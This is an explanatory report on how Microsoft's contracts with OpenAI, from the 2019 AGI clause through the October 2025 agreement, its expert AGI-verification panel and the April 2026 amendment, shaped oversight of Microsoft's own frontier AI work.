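# Safety oversight of Microsoft's own frontier AI after its 2025 agreement with OpenAI

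## What did Microsoft's contract with OpenAI forbid before October 2025?

Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor in 2019 and over the next six years built its AI products, including the assistant Copilot, mostly on OpenAI's models. Their contract gave Microsoft access to those models but barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own and from training models above a certain size. An agreement of 28 October 2025 lifted the ban on independent AGI work, and Microsoft set out to build its own frontier models.

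A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers make such a model by training it: they run huge quantities of text through a network and adjust, step by step, the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine its output. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the count of all arithmetic operations in the whole run. The unit is one operation, a FLOP (floating-point operation). For language models a common rule of thumb is

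C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text comes out at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute is a crude guide to ability, since better data and better methods get more out of the same budget. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, which makes it a convenient quantity to write into a contract or a law.

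AGI has no agreed technical definition. People loosely use the term for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as humans can, and much of the trouble between Microsoft and OpenAI came from putting such a vague term in a contract. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published promise to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and to act on the results, which may mean adding safeguards, restricting access or holding the model back. The promise matters most when it comes from the company that trains the model, because that company can test unfinished versions, knows what went into the training data and can stop training. A company that resells someone else's finished model can also test it and refuse to sell it, but only after the model has been trained.

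### The 2019 licence and the AGI clause

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and Microsoft dealt with it at first as a cloud vendor deals with a demanding customer. GeekWire, a technology news site, went through more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and found Microsoft's executives still lukewarm in 2018. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning the chips that AI models run on. By June 2019 Scott was writing to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and to Bill Gates that Google's lead in model training had made him "very, very worried". Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella and Scott preferred to back OpenAI, whose work on large language models they thought more promising than the alternatives. (The documents are a partial record, which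 Musk's side selected to support its case.)

Microsoft initially chose to depend on OpenAI. In July 2019 it invested $1 billion, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. From the start, then, the licensing plan covered only technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

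It was less clear where that limit lay. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's case, uses nearly the same wording in the singular, as The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reported. Brockman's announcement of the deal had described a more ambitious system, one that reaches world-expert level in more fields than any one person could. Neither description includes a test. The charter and contract wording, for example, leaves open how much work counts as "most" and how to measure it.

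Under the contract's AGI clause, OpenAI's board could move to cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology if it judged that the AI could outsmart humans. According to The Information, a technology news site, this was the only risk to Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran through 2030. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which draws on reporting by The Information and the Wall Street Journal, the clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from going solely to one profit-driven company.

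Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's review of the companies' public statements, describes Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void" at AGI. The Verge also reported a loss of rights to the technology in general. *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*, a short news summary from OODA Loop, describes a narrower loss, in which OpenAI could limit Microsoft's access to its future technology. The narrower version better fits the 2019 talk of licensing "pre-AGI" technology, since a model that Microsoft already used would not become AGI because a later one did. This is a guess, because it relies on a public announcement rather than the contract itself.

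In January 2023 Microsoft committed another $10 billion, and the companies gave AGI a second, financial definition. OpenAI's for-profit arm, set up in 2019, capped what investors could earn, though GeekWire quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, as saying the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". The Information, in a passage quoted by Willison, reported from documents OpenAI had given its investors that AGI would now count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion.

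The Decoder's account differs slightly. It reports that the new term, "Sufficient AGI", expanded the 2019 clause instead of replacing it. OpenAI's board would decide whether this threshold had been met, using a method Microsoft had to approve, and the systems only had to be capable of earning the required profits. The Decoder gives a figure of $92 billion for Microsoft alone, which is compatible with about $100 billion for all the early investors together.

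Court evidence supports the $92 billion as a financial projection, not as a definition of AGI. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 used that sum as the target return. GeekWire, which followed Nadella's testimony in May 2026, traced it to a memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to the company's board. The memo gave a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money. A footnote added an annual increase of 20% from 2025, enough to double the figure in four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). If the AGI test followed the investors' entitlement, as the reports suggest, the threshold for AGI would have risen every year for reasons unrelated to AI. The Decoder does note that the figure had risen since 2023.

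The profit test determined when a commercial entitlement ended, and it was close to useless for safety purposes. A model might help a novice with a dangerous pathogen long before it could earn anyone $100 billion, and a very profitable model might be harmless.

By 2025 the AGI clause had become a serious issue between the companies. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, and Microsoft wanted the clause removed and its rights extended past 2030. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that AGI was near. Nadella dismissed such claims as "AGI hype" and proposed 10 percent annual growth in the world economy as the test instead. According to The Decoder, one compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a threshold that would have taken longer to reach. In October 2025 the companies agreed instead that an independent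 expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

### The bar on AGI and the cap on compute

The contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI with its own staff and machines, and capped the size of the models it could train. These limits were separate from the AGI clause, which governed what Microsoft could take from OpenAI.

Before October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI independently. The companies' joint statement that month said Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which suggests that it previously could not. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) states that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* describes the company as "contractually prevented" from doing so. The evidence for the bar's end date is weaker. The Wall Street Journal,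 citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the bar was due to run until 2030, and The Decoder repeated this. The date is plausible because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology was also due to expire in 2030, but no named executive has confirmed it in any of this reporting.

The main source for the cap is Goldman and Kahn (2025), *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, a Fortune article built around an interview with Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman co-founded Inflection and has run Microsoft's consumer AI division, Microsoft AI (MAI), since March 2024. Goldman and Kahn report that the agreement kept Microsoft from building systems beyond a certain computing threshold, and quote Suleyman: "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation." His statement confirms on the record that Microsoft worked under a serious restriction, but it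 does not confirm the terms. The article gives no figure for the threshold and does not explain whether it was fixed or moved with the industry. A fixed cap would have restricted Microsoft more each year as rivals trained on more compute. None of these reports ties either limit to a particular round of the contract, whether 2019, 2021 or 2023.

Goldman and Kahn also make a common mistake in explaining the cap. They say it is measured in "FLOPS", the number of calculations a model performs per second. Written with a capital S, the abbreviation does usually mean operations per second, but that measures a computer's speed. A cap on the size of a model has to count the total number of operations in training, and their next sentence does refer to cumulative computing power. For example, a cluster that sustains 10¹⁸ operations per second for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster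 half the size performs the same number in 200 days and can produce the same model. If the cap had applied to speed, Microsoft could have trained a larger model by running the same computer for longer, which a cap on total operations prevents.

By the rule of thumb above, a compute cap limits parameters multiplied by training text, so "how large a model" is slightly inaccurate. Microsoft could have used the same allowance to train a big model on little text or a small model on a great deal. The models it built in these years were mostly small. According to The Decoder, its Phi family of language models began as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI's after the failure of Arrakis, an OpenAI model meant to cut Microsoft's running costs. Axios mentions smaller language models along with image and voice systems.

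The two limits probably needed each other, although this is inference and not reporting. A promise not to "pursue AGI" is very hard to police when the definition refers to most economically valuable work, because a general-purpose language model could be seen as a step towards AGI or simply as a product. A compute cap sets a numerical limit, which would have let Microsoft train small language models without an argument over the purpose of each one.

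### What the limits did for safety

While these limits held, Microsoft rarely had to make the hard decisions of a frontier developer. It had no frontier training runs of its own, so it did not have to decide whether to stop one. Its most capable products ran on models that OpenAI had trained and tested, and a joint board of the two companies was set up to review the most powerful models before release.

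The contract was not the only constraint. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build a second supercomputer for itself alongside the one for OpenAI, so its in-house AI researchers had to make do with less computing power. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft was "outsourcing" much of the core development and spoke of "a massive dependency". In an April 2022 email, he had written that he did not want Microsoft to end up as IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Even without the contract's bar and cap, Microsoft might still have trained few large models before 2024 because the chips were being used for OpenAI.

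Microsoft also depended on OpenAI for knowledge of how the models were built. After Suleyman arrived, his group found it hard to replicate what OpenAI had built. For weeks, according to the reporting, he accused OpenAI of withholding what the contract entitled Microsoft to, and The Decoder describes selective sharing that left Microsoft's teams struggling to understand techniques such as "chain of thought", in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. This account rests on The Information's reporting, not sworn testimony. If it is right, Microsoft only partly understood how the models it sold were made, which left it poorly placed to judge their risks and did not prepare it to judge the risks of its own models.

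Safety was not the purpose of the limits. Goldman and Kahn, Axios, Bloomberg and The Decoder all report them as terms of a business deal, and none mentions a safety reason. OpenAI's charter does not call for partners to stay out of AGI development, although keeping out one of the world's richest companies would seem to reduce the risk of what the charter calls "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". To address that risk, OpenAI promises in the charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.

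The limits would also have been odd safety rules. As reported, they restricted only Microsoft and left OpenAI free to train as large a model as it could afford. They applied whether or not a model was dangerous, and they did not require Microsoft to test the models it trained below the cap.

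## What did the October 2025 agreement allow Microsoft to do?

The agreement of 28 October 2025 allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own and extended its rights to OpenAI's technology. It also kept a limit on the computing power Microsoft could use when it built on that technology. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published the same summary that day, with eleven bullet points. The contract does not appear to be public, so most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from those bullet points.

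### What Microsoft gained

Microsoft may now pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". The summary gives no end date or safety condition for this right. It mentions no duty to test a model, share the results with OpenAI or let anyone else outside Microsoft examine them. Under the old bar, Microsoft did not have to make most of the decisions a frontier developer faces. The new agreement left those decisions to Microsoft's own policies and the law.

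Microsoft also kept its intellectual property (IP) rights to OpenAI's models and products. These rights now run through 2032 instead of 2030 and cover models that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI. They include the model weights (the trained parameters), the architecture (the design of the network), and the code for running models and for fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further to change its behaviour. Microsoft can therefore modify a model as well as resell it. For example, it can change how readily the model refuses dangerous requests, unless the contract contains restrictions that the summary leaves out. Microsoft therefore carries some of a developer's responsibility even for models it did not train.

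Microsoft has a separate, shorter right to OpenAI's research, which the companies define as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". It lasts through 2030 or until the expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. So for at least two years, 2031 and 2032, Microsoft would have a right to OpenAI's models but not to the methods behind them. If the panel verified AGI before the end of 2030, this gap would be longer and would start just as the models became most powerful. Microsoft's staff had reportedly already struggled to understand how OpenAI's models worked, and losing the right to the research could bring that problem back.

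It is hard to tell exactly what counts as research. The summary gives "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example but then excludes weights and architecture from the category, so it is unclear what happens to the weights of a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reads the terms as denying Microsoft the weights and core architecture of research models. The wording seems to me to support the opposite reading easily as well, since the passage describes rights that Microsoft keeps and lists internal models among them. Lockwood, a commentator who summarised the deal, also found the line between research and other IP unclear. The answer matters for safety because a developer may use its strongest model internally before releasing it, and a partner would need access to that model, not just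 to released ones, to learn of a new danger early.

As part of the exchange for these terms, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst whom Nolan quotes, thought Microsoft had given up an exclusivity it "was struggling to meet anyway" in return for long-term access to the technology. The deal may not have freed many chips for Microsoft's own research, because the Azure order commits a great deal of data-centre capacity to OpenAI.

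### The remaining limit on compute

Microsoft faced a compute limit only if it used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI. The companies described these "compute thresholds" as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today" but gave no number. The published terms set no compute limit on models that Microsoft built without OpenAI's IP.

The news report *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* describes the thresholds as a minimum that Microsoft's models "must exceed". That makes little sense, because Microsoft could then use OpenAI's methods only in training runs larger than anyone had yet attempted. A maximum fits better with the cap in the earlier contract. Crossing a threshold may also have triggered a further duty, such as getting OpenAI's consent, rather than being forbidden outright.

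The unit of the limit is also uncertain. "The size of systems used to train leading models" most naturally refers to the size of the computers, not the total number of training operations, and a limit on computer size would be easier to get around.

The companies also did not explain whether the thresholds would rise over time. They compared the thresholds with the leading models of October 2025, a comparison that will soon be out of date. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, expects the compute used for frontier training to grow a thousandfold in three years, or tenfold a year if the growth is steady. At that pace, the largest training runs would reach a fixed threshold of ten times the 2025 level in one year and a threshold of a hundred times in two. Suleyman is an executive with a commercial interest in selling models, so his forecast may be too high. But even if compute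 grew only about threefold a year, half the pace on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold margin would last only about four years.

Anyone with the training records can count operations, but it is harder to decide when the limit applied. Whether Microsoft "uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI" depends on its purpose and on what counts as use. Purpose is as hard to police here as it was under the old bar. Copying OpenAI's weights into a new model would clearly count as use, but it is less clear whether the limit would cover a model that Microsoft trained from scratch with engineers who had studied OpenAI's confidential methods. Nolan points out that Microsoft could apply what it learned from those methods to its own AGI models, so this was a realistic case from the start.

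Judging by its design, the limit mainly protected OpenAI. It stopped a much richer partner from combining OpenAI's methods with more computing power to reach AGI first. Neither company gave a safety reason for the limit, and it would have worked badly as a safety rule because it exempted equally dangerous models built without OpenAI's IP. It also ended once AGI was declared, when a rule meant to contain dangerous systems would be most needed.

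### What "appropriate safety guardrails" means

In the terms on Microsoft's rights, the companies referred explicitly to safety only once, when they gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". They did not define the phrase. In AI, "guardrails" usually means measures that keep a model from causing harm, such as filters on its output or limits on who may use it. Here the word could also cover conditions on Microsoft itself, such as security standards for storing the weights or a review before release.

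If the guardrails are features of the model, OpenAI could build them in before handing the model over, but Microsoft, with the weights and the fine-tuning code, might be able to remove them. If they are conditions on access, OpenAI could presumably refuse to deliver a model until Microsoft met them. That would give OpenAI a veto over Microsoft's most valuable asset, which Microsoft seems very unlikely to accept without a detailed definition in the contract.

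The summary also does not specify whether OpenAI, Microsoft or an outside body judges what is "appropriate". The expert panel's published task was to verify a declaration of AGI, and nothing in the summary extends that task to safeguards. An unpublished part of the contract may settle the matter. The companies may also have agreed on the phrase because they could not agree on anything more specific, and left the details for later.

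Nine days later, Microsoft's head of AI, Suleyman (2025), raised similar questions publicly in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He asked how certain developers could be that they would not lose control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), "who makes that assessment", and what limitations and guardrails such a system should have. The essay is about Microsoft's own future systems rather than the contract, and it offers no definition that the contract could have used. Suleyman also concedes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer on how to guarantee safety.

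### Whether the terms survived 2026

The compute thresholds and the guardrail condition were still in force in late February 2026. When OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Willison dates to 27 February, that nothing in the announcements changed the terms they had shared in October.

It is unclear which of the October 2025 terms still apply after 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Microsoft's announcement does not mention compute thresholds, research rights, guardrails or models built after AGI. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change, which suggests that the earlier terms on these subjects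 still apply. But the companies presented this amendment as a simplification, and it made the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, so they may also have dropped other terms that depended on AGI. I would not put much weight on either argument without the text of the amendment.

Microsoft's securities filings do not settle the question. The Form 8-K that Microsoft (2025) filed in October, a notice to investors of major events, lists the blog post, a press release and a slide presentation as exhibits, but not the contract. Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the quarter to March, describes the deal in its accounting notes only as "a new definitive agreement" that extends the partnership. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June, uses nearly the same words. The 10-K's accounting note on OpenAI gives Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI ($24.1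 billion) and its stake in the company (about 25%), but no thresholds or guardrails.

The exhibits from Musk's lawsuit are even less useful, because the contract made public there, as The Verge reported, is the 36-page agreement from 2019, six years before the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public may offer a better chance of seeing the 2025 contract. US rules generally require a company to file its material contracts when it goes public, though it can redact parts of them. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted its draft registration confidentially in June 2026, so that filing did not make the contract public.

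### What Microsoft did with the freedom

On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with himself as its first leader. Its stated aim was "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and tends to specialise in particular problems. In an essay, Suleyman named medicine, clean energy and personal AI companions as early uses, and argued that specialised systems would be easier to contain than a highly autonomous general one.

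Suleyman also promised restraint. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the team would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quoted Suleyman calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". Suleyman later told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. These are an executive's statements to the press, and they include no test for deciding when a system has become that dangerous.

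Microsoft's business aim was self-sufficiency, which it had pursued since before the agreement. Goldman and Kahn report that by November 2025 Microsoft AI had been working towards it for about a year, starting while the old limits still applied. Suleyman told them it would take several years before Microsoft was fully on the path to the frontier. *Microsoft Moves Toward AI Self-Sufficiency Amid Evolving OpenAI Ties*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, summarises a later Financial Times interview in which Suleyman spoke of "true self-sufficiency".

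On 2 June 2026 Microsoft announced seven in-house models for reasoning, coding, images, transcription and voice. The seven seem to include two cheaper "Flash" variants, one of which was not yet available. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is a medium-sized reasoning model that testers preferred to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Microsoft's own blind comparisons. The models cover a broader range of uses than the specialised systems in the November essay, although Microsoft also announced plans to build a medical model with the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group.

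Suleyman wrote that Microsoft had built every component of its reasoning models itself and had not distilled them from other labs' models, meaning it had not trained them on those models' output. If so, the compute thresholds probably did not apply to MAI-Thinking-1, which as a medium-sized model would be unlikely to reach them anyway. Microsoft could still have used OpenAI's confidential methods, which it had a right to study, without distilling OpenAI's models. The claim to have built everything in-house is stronger evidence that it did not use them, but an engineer can write all the code for a training method that someone else invented.

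That month Suleyman said Microsoft had been "set free" and promised a rapid increase in computing power over the following year (*Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI*, 2026). Self-sufficiency was still a long-term mission in August, when Foley interviewed Ali Farhadi, who by then led the team (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026).

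## What was the AGI panel for, and does it still matter?

The expert panel was meant to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights. In April 2026 the companies removed most of those consequences, which left the panel with little to decide.

### How a declaration would have worked

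Until October 2025, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* calls the board's authority exclusive. M.G. Siegler, a technology commentator, describes the board as consulting others, but not as needing their consent. According to Nolan, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would use some high-performing model to declare AGI prematurely.

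Under the October 2025 agreement, declaring AGI was still up to OpenAI, but an independent panel then had to verify the declaration. The panel had nothing to decide until OpenAI made one, and the published terms gave neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to start the process. *Computing* therefore overstates the change when it describes the power to declare AGI as shifting from OpenAI's board to the panel.

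The summary that OpenAI and Microsoft published in October implies these consequences:

| Term | Panel verifies AGI | Panel refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Ends, though some payments may come later | Continues |
| Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research methods | Ends | Continues through 2030 |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (the service through which other companies' software uses the models) | Ends | Continues |
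| Microsoft's right to models and products | Continues through 2032, with "appropriate safety guardrails" after AGI | Continues through 2032 |
| Compute thresholds when Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI | End | Unclear |

The companies wrote that exclusivity would last "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" without mentioning the panel, so it is unclear whether the panel had to verify AGI first. Finviz's *Microsoft Locks In 20% Of OpenAI's Revenue Until 2032* interprets the wording to mean that it did, and *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* interprets the API terms the same way. They are probably right, because otherwise OpenAI could have ended the exclusivity by itself, and the panel would have protected only part of what Microsoft cared about.

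The compute thresholds are harder to interpret. They applied "prior to AGI being declared", so on a literal reading OpenAI's declaration alone would have lifted the limit on Microsoft, even if the panel then refused to verify it. OpenAI probably did not want that, and the contract is presumably more precise than the summary.

### A hypothetical declaration

Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI on 1 January 2028, with the October terms still in force and its revenue steady at $50 billion a year (a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple). According to Finviz, citing The Information, Microsoft's share is 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which here would be $10 billion a year. The share runs until 2032, according to the Finviz headline.

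If the panel had agreed, OpenAI would have saved $10 billion a year for five years, apart from any payments it still owed on earlier revenue. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and so had a claim on that share of the savings, which would have reduced its net loss to about $7.3 billion a year. Microsoft would also have lost the right to OpenAI's research methods three years early, while it was trying to build AGI itself. Its rivals in cloud computing would have gained as well, because OpenAI could have started selling its API through Amazon or Google.

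Microsoft would still have had rights to the AGI model through 2032, subject to the guardrails, and the compute thresholds would no longer have limited what it built with OpenAI's technology. Under the old clause, it had risked losing access to that technology.

OpenAI might also have saved less than this, because Microsoft was paying it a share of some revenue too. If the panel's verdict had ended the payments in both directions, OpenAI would have lost that income. The companies did not publish how much Microsoft paid.

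If the panel had refused to confirm that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would have kept its $10 billion a year, its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's methods. Under the published terms, OpenAI would have been no worse off than if it had never declared AGI, although a public refusal would have been embarrassing. A declaration looks like a low-risk bet, with an expected saving of $5 billion in this example even at a one-in-ten chance of success, so the contract needed a rule on how soon OpenAI could try again after a refusal. The companies published no such rule.

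An early declaration of AGI was a plausible worry. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* describes months in which AI developers had changed the criteria for AGI, often in ways that made it seem close. It quotes Altman as saying in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI".

### What the companies left out

The companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI. They did not disclose who would be on the panel or how its members would be chosen, as *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* pointed out on the day of the deal. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* adds that they gave no criteria and no definition of AGI.

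The Decoder also reports that the two companies would appoint the panel. That is plausible, but the October summary does not specify who appoints it. "Independent" could describe a panel of academics with no ties to either company, or one whose members both companies choose and pay. In the second case, a member who hoped for more work from either company might hesitate to rule against it.

No public source describes the evidence the panel would have seen. To judge an AGI claim properly, the experts would have needed weeks or months to test the model themselves on tasks they chose. If they had only read OpenAI's test results, they could have checked its reasoning but would have had to trust its data. The companies also did not publish a deadline, a voting rule or a standard of proof. The word "verify" suggests that OpenAI had to make its case and that an undecided panel would have declined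 to confirm the claim, but the result of a split vote would have depended on whether the panel needed a majority or unanimity.

This secrecy is ordinary by commercial standards. Business contracts often refer a disputed technical question, such as the value of a company's shares, to an outside expert whose finding binds both sides. The expert works for the parties and normally doesn't have to explain the finding to the public. The AGI panel looks much like one of these arrangements, although the question it has to answer is harder than usual.

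There is no public sign that the panel ever met. Neither company has announced a declaration of AGI, and without one the panel had no work to do. The companies may have privately chosen members in advance, but they have not named any.

### Can a contract define AGI?

The companies referred to their contract's definition of AGI in February 2026 but have not published it. It may be the 2019 wording, the 2023 profit test (about $100 billion), a combination of the two, or something new.

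The panel's decision could have depended on small differences in how AGI was defined. The 2019 contract, as quoted by The Verge, requires a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Nolan paraphrases OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. An AI that only matched human accountants and programmers would meet the definition in Nolan's paraphrase but not the one in the contract. Because the contract's wording omits "cognitive", the panel would also have had to decide how to count physical work such as cooking, nursing and bricklaying.

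The panel would also have had to decide how reliable the system must be. Nadella raised this problem in an interview on the day of the deal, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025). He called current models "jagged", meaning very good at some things and brittle at others, and argued that reliability may rise from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% much more slowly than headline benchmark scores improve. He preferred to measure progress by how robust a system is in a particular field, such as coding.

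The panel might have found that an AI system outperformed humans on single steps but not on whole jobs, because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If a job has 100 steps, any single error ruins the result, and errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly in only about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step it succeeds in about 90% of attempts, and at 99.99% in about 99%. Real work is more forgiving than this because people and AI systems can notice and correct mistakes, but the panel would then have had to decide how much human correction to allow.

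Both chief executives had already dismissed the term "AGI". According to TBPN Digest, Nadella said that he and Altman agreed it had become "nonsensical" because people had redefined it so often. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes Altman calling it "not a super useful term" in August 2025. The same article reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, planned to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came. A company can easily claim to have met a goal if it waits until then to define it, and the panel was supposed to prevent this kind of flexibility in the contract.

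The Decoder harshly criticizes the arrangement, arguing that the companies turned a scientific milestone into a bargaining chip, a label they could apply or withdraw whenever it suited them. This is fair to the AGI clause as a whole but rather unfair to the panel, which made it harder for OpenAI to apply the label at its own convenience. Before October 2025, OpenAI didn't need anyone else to verify its claim.

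Vague terms are also common in contracts. Merger agreements, for example, often let a buyer withdraw after a "material adverse effect" on the company it is buying, and judges decide what that means. Judges can look at earlier rulings in similar cases, but nobody has ever ruled on whether a system is AGI. The verdict would therefore have depended heavily on who sat on the panel. An expert who thinks AGI must handle physical work and one who thinks it need only handle office work could disagree about the same test results without either being mistaken. The missing details about the panel's members and their selection therefore matter more than they would for a panel that values shares.

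### Was the panel a safety body?

The panel came out of a commercial negotiation. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* explains that Microsoft had considerable leverage because OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure, and half of a $40 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Nolan calls the panel a win for Microsoft. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sought safety commitments as a condition of allowing the restructuring, and told Fortune that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Those concessions came from the state's own talks with OpenAI, and the companies did not connect them with the panel.

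The panel's question was also the wrong one for a safety body. The panel had to judge whether a system was capable enough to count as AGI, but as with the profit test of 2023, a system could be dangerous well before it passed. OpenAI chose when to ask for a judgment, and would presumably have asked only once it had a finished model to show. Under the published terms, the panel would have had no role if OpenAI had built something alarming and kept quiet about it.

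No published term let the panel stop a training run or a release, a power some other review bodies have. A finding that OpenAI had built AGI would mostly have removed restrictions, whereas a safety body would be expected to add them for such a capable system. OpenAI could have sold its API through more clouds, and Microsoft could have used OpenAI's technology without a compute limit.

The panel was never a check on the models Microsoft trains itself. The agreement that created the panel also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI, but the published terms required verification only when OpenAI declared AGI. If Microsoft had reached AGI first, it would not have needed verification, because none of the payments depended on what Microsoft built.

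There is still a reasonable case that the panel would have helped. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* stresses that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unilaterally and that outside experts would have to sign off. AI companies usually report their own results and choose which ones to publish, but a panel with real access to the model would have independently tested at least one major claim. If the companies had published a positive verdict, it would have given governments a more credible warning than a press release from a company with $50 billion to gain. A negative verdict would have corrected an exaggerated claim before lawmakers or investors acted on it.

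The verdict might also have had one direct effect on safety, by determining when the undefined guardrails on Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models began to apply.

This case depends on access to the model and on publication, and the companies promised neither. It also leaves out the power that the nonprofit's board lost when the panel was introduced. The old clause let that board decide whether AGI had been reached, and the board could have used this power to keep AGI from going solely to Microsoft. Under the October agreement, the board could no longer act alone, and even a successful declaration would have left Microsoft with rights to the AGI model. On paper, the old clause did more than the panel to limit who could use AGI, though the board might never have used its power against its largest investor.

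### From the February statement to the April amendment

The panel stayed in place through its first public test, OpenAI's new funding and partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had changed neither the contract's definition of AGI nor the procedure for verifying it. This was an unusual point to include in a statement about funding, and it suggests that the companies still expected investors to care who would decide whether AGI had been reached, and how.

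The same statement describes two terms that OpenAI would have escaped if the panel had verified AGI at that point. The first was the revenue share, which covered income from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so Microsoft would receive part of OpenAI's income from the Amazon deal. The second kept Azure as the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" API, which handles each request separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Any such requests arising from the work with Amazon would have to run on Microsoft's machines.

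On 27 April 2026, six months after the original deal, the companies renegotiated it and removed the problem. Microsoft accepted a non-exclusive licence, and OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reports that the percentage is 20 and that the companies did not specify the cap.

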